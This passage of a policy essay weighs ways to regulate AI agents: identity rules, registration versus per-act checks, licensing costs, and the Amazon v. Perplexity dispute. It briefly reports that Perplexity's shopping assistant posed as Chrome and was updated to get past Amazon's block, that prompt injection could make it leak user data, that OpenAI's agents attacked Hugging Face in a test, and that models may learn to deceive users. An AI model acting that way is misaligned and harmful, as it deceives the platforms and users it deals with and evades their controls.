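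- Police could often trace an abusive user through network addresses, and websites could remove the post. Someone who hid behind another person's computer could just as easily use another person's registration number.
- The rule covered nearly every major Korean website and treated citizens "as if they are all potential wrongdoers".
- Long storage raised the risk of leaks and misuse, including by police who obtained the data for one purpose and used it for another.
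- Users could move to foreign websites, which put Korean ones at a disadvantage.
- Research that the regulator itself had submitted showed no significant fall in defamatory posts.
- People unsure of what the law allowed might say nothing, and foreigners without a registration number couldn't post at all.

Choi's *Constitutional Court Rules 5:4 Constitutional Validity of Real-Name System on Public Institution* reports that the court later upheld a narrower rule, in 2022, requiring identity checks on forums run by public bodies. Five judges thought these forums needed more responsible users. The other four would have struck the rule down because they thought people needed anonymity most when discussing public affairs, but the court needs six votes to strike down a law.

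#### How far this applies to agents

The ruling gives little reason not to identify the principal behind a payment. The bank already knows who the heating firm's owner is, and paying an invoice isn't political speech. The ruling would matter much more if the owner asked the same agent to post a complaint about the mayor and the website had to ask for ID first.

The practical problems apply more readily to agent IDs. A principal can move to a foreign deployer, as Korean users moved to foreign websites. Fraudsters can use a stolen identity, as they have with registered SIM cards. But the Korean studies can't show whether agent IDs would reduce fraud, because they measured how people write when they know the police could find them. An agent doesn't worry about being found, so an ID can deter only its principal.

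Pairwise identifiers would have made the 2011 breach less harmful, since the websites would have held codes instead of names and registration numbers. But they would not have resolved the court's concern about free speech. The regulator had argued that the rule preserved anonymity because the public never saw anyone's name. The judges disagreed, because people who know the authorities can find them may still decide not to post.

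## What each kind of rule costs developers and new entrants

Rules on AI agents could burden some companies more than others, as South Korea's real-name rule burdened domestic websites more than foreign ones. The difference would depend largely on whether a company pays once to register or pays a small amount for each act.

### One registration or thousands of checks

Let *F* be the cost of one registration, including the fee and the paperwork, and *c* the cost of running one check. A check will also refuse some legitimate acts by mistake. If it refuses a share *f* of them, and each wrong refusal costs the principal *v*, then checking costs an average of *c* + *f* × *v* per legitimate act. Registration and checks cost the same when the number of acts is

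*n* = *F* / (*c* + *f* × *v*).

Suppose a registration costs 200 euros and each check costs 2 cents. The check wrongly refuses one in 1,000 legitimate acts, and each mistake costs the owner 30 euros in delays and phone calls. (These numbers are invented, like the others in this comparison.) Wrong refusals then add an average of 3 cents per act, bringing the total cost of checking to 5 cents per act. At that rate, checking costs as much as registration after 4,000 acts, so *n* is 4,000.

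If the heating firm's agent carries out 20 such acts every working day, it passes 4,000 after 200 working days, and registering it once would then have been cheaper than checking everything it did. But an agent might create a helper that exists for ten seconds and places three orders. Checking those orders costs 15 cents, while registering the helper costs 200 euros. Software could perhaps issue an identifier for less than 15 cents, but no official could review an application for that price.

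The remedy is to register something that outlasts the agent, because *n* then includes the acts of every agent under the same entry. Suppose a provider has 10,000 customers, whose agents create a million of these helpers in a year, and the helpers place 3 million orders.

| What the law requires | Total cost | Cost per order |
|---|---|---|
| Registration of each helper | 200 million euros | About 67 euros |
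| Registration of each customer | 2 million euros | About 67 cents |
| Registration of the provider | 200 euros | Less than 0.01 cents |
| A check on each order | 150,000 euros | 5 cents |

Registering customers could cost much less than the table shows if the register accepted identity checks their banks had already done. Registering only the provider is cheapest, but an authority can't examine a company carefully for 200 euros. The comparison also leaves out how much harm each rule prevents, so the cheapest option isn't necessarily the best.

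A more thorough licence would favour large providers. If it cost 50,000 euros a year, a provider whose agents carried out 100 million acts would pay 0.05 cents per act. A new competitor with 100,000 acts would pay 50 cents, ten times the cost of the checks. Waiting for approval can cost even more. A start-up that spends 60,000 euros a month and waits six months will spend 360,000 euros before it has a customer. Registration may also bring indirect costs if registered firms then have to build their own checks. The CFTC recognised such costs in its estimates for Regulation AT.

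Checks can disadvantage newcomers too. A bank's fraud software may treat an unfamiliar agent as suspicious, and if it wrongly refuses 1% of that agent's payments instead of 0.1%, the average cost rises from 5 to 32 cents. The start-up that built the agent isn't billed for this, but its customers notice more failed payments.

### Ball and Ramakrishnan's case against relying on use-based rules

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that rules on how people use AI can be just as burdensome as rules on AI models, and often more so. Many people who worry about the burden of AI regulation favor rules on uses and want to leave developers free to experiment. Ball and Ramakrishnan are writing about "frontier" AI, the most advanced systems, which they say only five to ten American companies produce.

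The main example is HB 1709, a bill that Texas legislators seriously considered until March 2025. It would have applied to AI systems that make decisions with a "material impact" on a person's access to services such as banking, or to opportunities such as jobs. Developers, distributors and business users would have had to write risk management plans and impact assessments for every such use. The bill defined "decision" broadly enough to include small steps towards a final decision.

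Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a business that advertises a job on social media. The platform's algorithm decides who sees the advertisement, so the business might need an impact assessment and a risk management plan just to post it. It might even need them if an employee had used a language model to draft the job description. (They describe the business as small, although by their own account the bill exempted users that officially count as small businesses.)

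Developers would lose customers. Some companies would avoid AI because of the paperwork, and in others senior managers would take control of how employees used it. Ball and Ramakrishnan think this would slow innovation, citing researcher Jeffrey Ding's finding that the economic benefits of a general-purpose technology often come from many people trying it out in their own work.

They also doubt that legislators can list the dangerous uses of a general-purpose system in advance. Some dangers arise before anyone uses the system. If a model learns during training to deceive people, its users, who may be the ones it deceives, have little chance of noticing.

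Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead regulate large AI developers as companies. Their sample text would cover anyone who spends more than $1 billion in a year on developing general-purpose AI. This would exempt start-ups, and regulators would find annual spending easier to track than the technical details of each model. The duties could range from publishing safety information to constant inspection like that of nuclear power plants. Ball and Ramakrishnan don't choose between these, partly because they may disagree.

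They don't want company-level rules to be the only rules on AI, and they accept that some rules on uses may be necessary. Their argument doesn't cover systems built for one narrow task, such as processing insurance claims. They also admit that they have no very good answer to the risks outside the largest companies if dangerous capabilities spread to many smaller developers.

The Texas example is convincing as a criticism of HB 1709, but it applies less to checks made when an action takes effect. Writing an assessment costs roughly the same whether a company uses the system once or a million times. HB 1709 would therefore have imposed a cost like *F* on each kind of use, even though it would have regulated what people did with AI. The heating firm doesn't have to write anything for a check such as a bank comparing two account numbers.

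Those who would regulate only uses argue that a law should forbid harmful uses of AI and leave other uses alone. The AI researcher Andrew Ng, who opposed a California bill on large models in 2024, compares AI to an electric motor, which can go into a blender or a guided bomb. Fraud, for example, is already illegal with or without an AI agent, and a company that doesn't commit fraud has no forms to fill in. Texas moved in this direction in June 2025, when it enacted a law that bans AI systems intended for certain purposes, such as unlawful discrimination, but doesn't require private companies in general to write impact assessments.

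Those who would regulate only use seem to have the better argument on payments and phone calls, where the harm occurs at a known place and legislators can describe it. Their argument is much weaker for the attack on Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents carried out during an internal test, before there was any customer whose use a law could restrict. Rules for large developers could cover such a test without covering a small company that buys access to a model and builds the heating firm's agent with it. The two approaches can therefore coexist without making that company comply with both sets of rules.

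### Evidence from other licences

There seem to be no studies yet of what registration or licensing costs the developers of AI agents. The closest evidence, from other markets, suggests that licences often reduce competition.

The economist Chiara Farronato and colleagues studied tradespeople on an online platform for home services. In places with stricter licensing rules, customers had fewer tradespeople to choose from and paid higher prices, but they weren't more satisfied. Customers also paid much more attention to reviews and prices than to whether someone had a licence. But customer ratings measure ordinary quality better than the risk of rare disasters, since a customer may give five stars to someone who has installed a dangerous boiler. Preventing rare disasters is a large part of the case for licensing agents.

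New York's licence for virtual-currency businesses, introduced in 2015, is a closer comparison for AI agents because it applies to software companies that can easily serve customers elsewhere. The application fee was $5,000, but the exchange Bitstamp put the full cost of its application at about $100,000. At least ten companies stopped serving New York. Their departure is weak evidence that the licence was a mistake, because the licence is partly meant to drive out unsafe companies. The American arm of the exchange FTX had no New York licence when the group collapsed in 2022, so New Yorkers had less exposure to it than people in other states.

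Rules on conduct can also deter new entrants. Rebecca Janssen and colleagues examined about 4 million apps in Google's app store around May 2018, when the EU's data protection law took effect. They found that the law led about a third of the available apps to leave and halved the entry of new apps. The law resembles an action-based rule because it applies to anyone who handles personal data. But much of the work it requires, such as documenting how an app uses data, is a fixed cost that a small developer can't spread over many users.

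A gatekeeper's checks have fixed costs too. Google says it has spent more than $100 million on Content ID, which compares videos on YouTube with copyrighted material. In the first half of 2021 the system made more than 700 million claims against videos, and uploaders successfully disputed about 2.2 million of them. That is an error rate of about 0.3%, though some uploaders with a good case probably didn't dispute the claim. A new video site couldn't easily afford such a system. Similarly, a law that required every bank to run sophisticated checks on agents could make it harder to start a bank, even if it cost agent developers very little.

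The most useful missing figure for AI agents is *f*, the share of their legitimate acts that banks and platforms refuse. If banks published *f* separately for agents that identify themselves and those that don't, developers could tell whether identification was worth its cost.

### Amazon and the undeclared shopping agent

A developer that identifies its agent can also lose access to customers. In November 2025 Amazon sued Perplexity, an AI company whose Comet web browser includes an assistant that can shop for its user. According to PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*, Amazon alleged that Comet's assistant identified itself as Google Chrome, so that it looked like a human customer.

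Amazon says it asked Perplexity several times to stop. In August 2025 it put up a technical barrier against the assistant, and within 24 hours Perplexity released a version that got around it. In October, Amazon's lawyer demanded that the assistant identify itself and that Perplexity respect whatever Amazon decided about agents in its shop (Kaba (2025), *Demand to Cease and Desist*). An agent that identified itself would thus have made it easy for Amazon to refuse it.

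Amazon had some good reasons to want to know when a visitor was Comet. Security researchers had shown that prompt injection could make Comet reveal users' data. Amazon also has to remove visits by machines before it bills advertisers, who pay to reach humans. It said its engineers had spent a lot of time learning to tell Comet apart from ordinary customers, and it claimed damages well above $260,000.

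Perplexity replied that people should be free to choose their own assistant, and that Comet kept users' passwords on their own devices. It accused Amazon of protecting its advertising business, which earned $17.7 billion in the third quarter of 2025. Assistants can bypass advertisements by going straight to the product a shopper wants.

#### What the courts decided

Amazon relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a 1986 federal anti-hacking law, and a similar California law. In March 2026 a district judge ordered Perplexity to keep its assistant out of Amazon's shop for the time being. About a week later the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, put the order on hold, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026).

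On 4 August the appeals court overturned the order. Its reasoning depended on how the assistant works, which *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) describes. The browser runs on the user's computer and loads Amazon's pages. The assistant sends screenshots of those pages to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions on where to go next. The judges concluded that the assistant is a tool and that the user, not Perplexity, gains access to Amazon's computers. Amazon was therefore unlikely to win under either law.

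The appeals court judges wrote that keeping the ban on Perplexity "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology", according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026).

The ruling is narrow. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) quotes the court's statement that it was not creating a general legal regime for AI agents. The court left open whether Perplexity might be liable on other grounds, and noted in a footnote that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service. In a comment published with McCarthy's article, law professor Eric Goldman asks whether Amazon could now take action against the users instead.

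Amazon already knew which customer was behind each order, because the assistant worked inside that customer's account. But it had no sign that an agent was placing the order. A rule that only ties an agent to its principal would have added almost nothing. The dispute was about whether an agent must reveal that it is an agent, and whether a shop may then turn it away.

On 10 September the Ninth Circuit left its ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Constantin (2026) reports in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* that Amazon then changed its approach, filing an amended complaint on 21 September that relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals judges. The case is back in the district court, which has not yet decided whether Perplexity is liable.

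The evening before it filed that complaint, Amazon began blocking Meta's assistant, Muse, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the assistant. Users saw a notice saying that an unauthorised AI agent was violating Amazon's terms. Amazon said Muse didn't identify itself and appeared to store customers' login details, though Meta had said Muse couldn't see passwords. Amazon compared such agents to food delivery apps, which it said should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part.

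#### How identification can exclude competitors

Amazon recognised Comet and Muse without their help, but it says recognising Comet took a lot of work. If the law required every agent to declare itself, a platform could use one simple filter to exclude all of them, or only its competitors' agents. Amazon's own shopping assistant, Rufus, covers only products sold on Amazon. McSherry, Noble and Crocker (2026), in *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation*, argue that Amazon has an interest in keeping out an assistant that compares prices across shops. They wrote for a digital rights group and several allies that supported Perplexity in the appeal.

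The brief cites an estimate that consumers pay an extra $7.3 billion a year for flights because airlines such as Southwest undermined price-comparison services. This shows why a seller might want a ban on shopping agents, but the figure is about airlines and older software, so it doesn't measure what a ban would cost.

Strictly requiring agents to identify themselves would also affect people who test platforms. The brief describes how journalists used a program that posed as an ordinary customer and found that Amazon's ranking hid the best deals from many shoppers. If the program had been required to identify itself, Amazon could have shown it different results. A legislator could exempt researchers, but would then have to decide who counts as a researcher.

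Most shops may have little reason to exclude agents. A payments consultant told PPC Land that almost all the merchants his firm speaks to are keen to work with them. A shop that depends on new customers will probably welcome an agent that brings some. The danger of exclusion is greatest where a platform is so large that an agent is of little use without it, and where the platform earns money from human attention.

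#### A right of access

Senator Warner's AI AGENT Act would answer this with its right of access for registered agents, which could make a start-up's registration costs worthwhile.

Deciding which reasons for refusal are good enough is difficult. Amazon had a real concern about Comet's security and an equally real interest in advertising. A platform that can refuse agents on security grounds can cite a real weakness in a competitor's agent and overlook similar weaknesses in its own. Someone would have to compare the two agents, and a start-up might run out of money before the comparison was finished.

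European banking law has a precedent. Since 2018, banks in the EU have had to let authorised companies start payments from a customer's account if the customer agrees. These companies must identify themselves to the bank, and they generally need a licence and at least 50,000 euros of capital. In exchange, a bank can refuse them only for objective reasons related to fraud or unauthorised access, and it must report any refusal to its regulator.

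Policies on sharing bank data seem to help new companies. The economists Tania Babina, Greg Buchak and Will Gornall compared countries and found that investment in financial technology start-ups rose after governments adopted such policies. Governments may have adopted them where the industry was already promising, which would make the effect look larger than it is.

A legal right to connect doesn't guarantee a usable connection. In 2020 the European Banking Authority had to explain which bank practices counted as illegal obstacles to licensed companies' access to customer accounts. Some banks made customers type in their account numbers or confirm their consent again, and some required licensed companies to complete an extra registration. A shopping platform could slow an agent's purchases just as much without formally refusing any.
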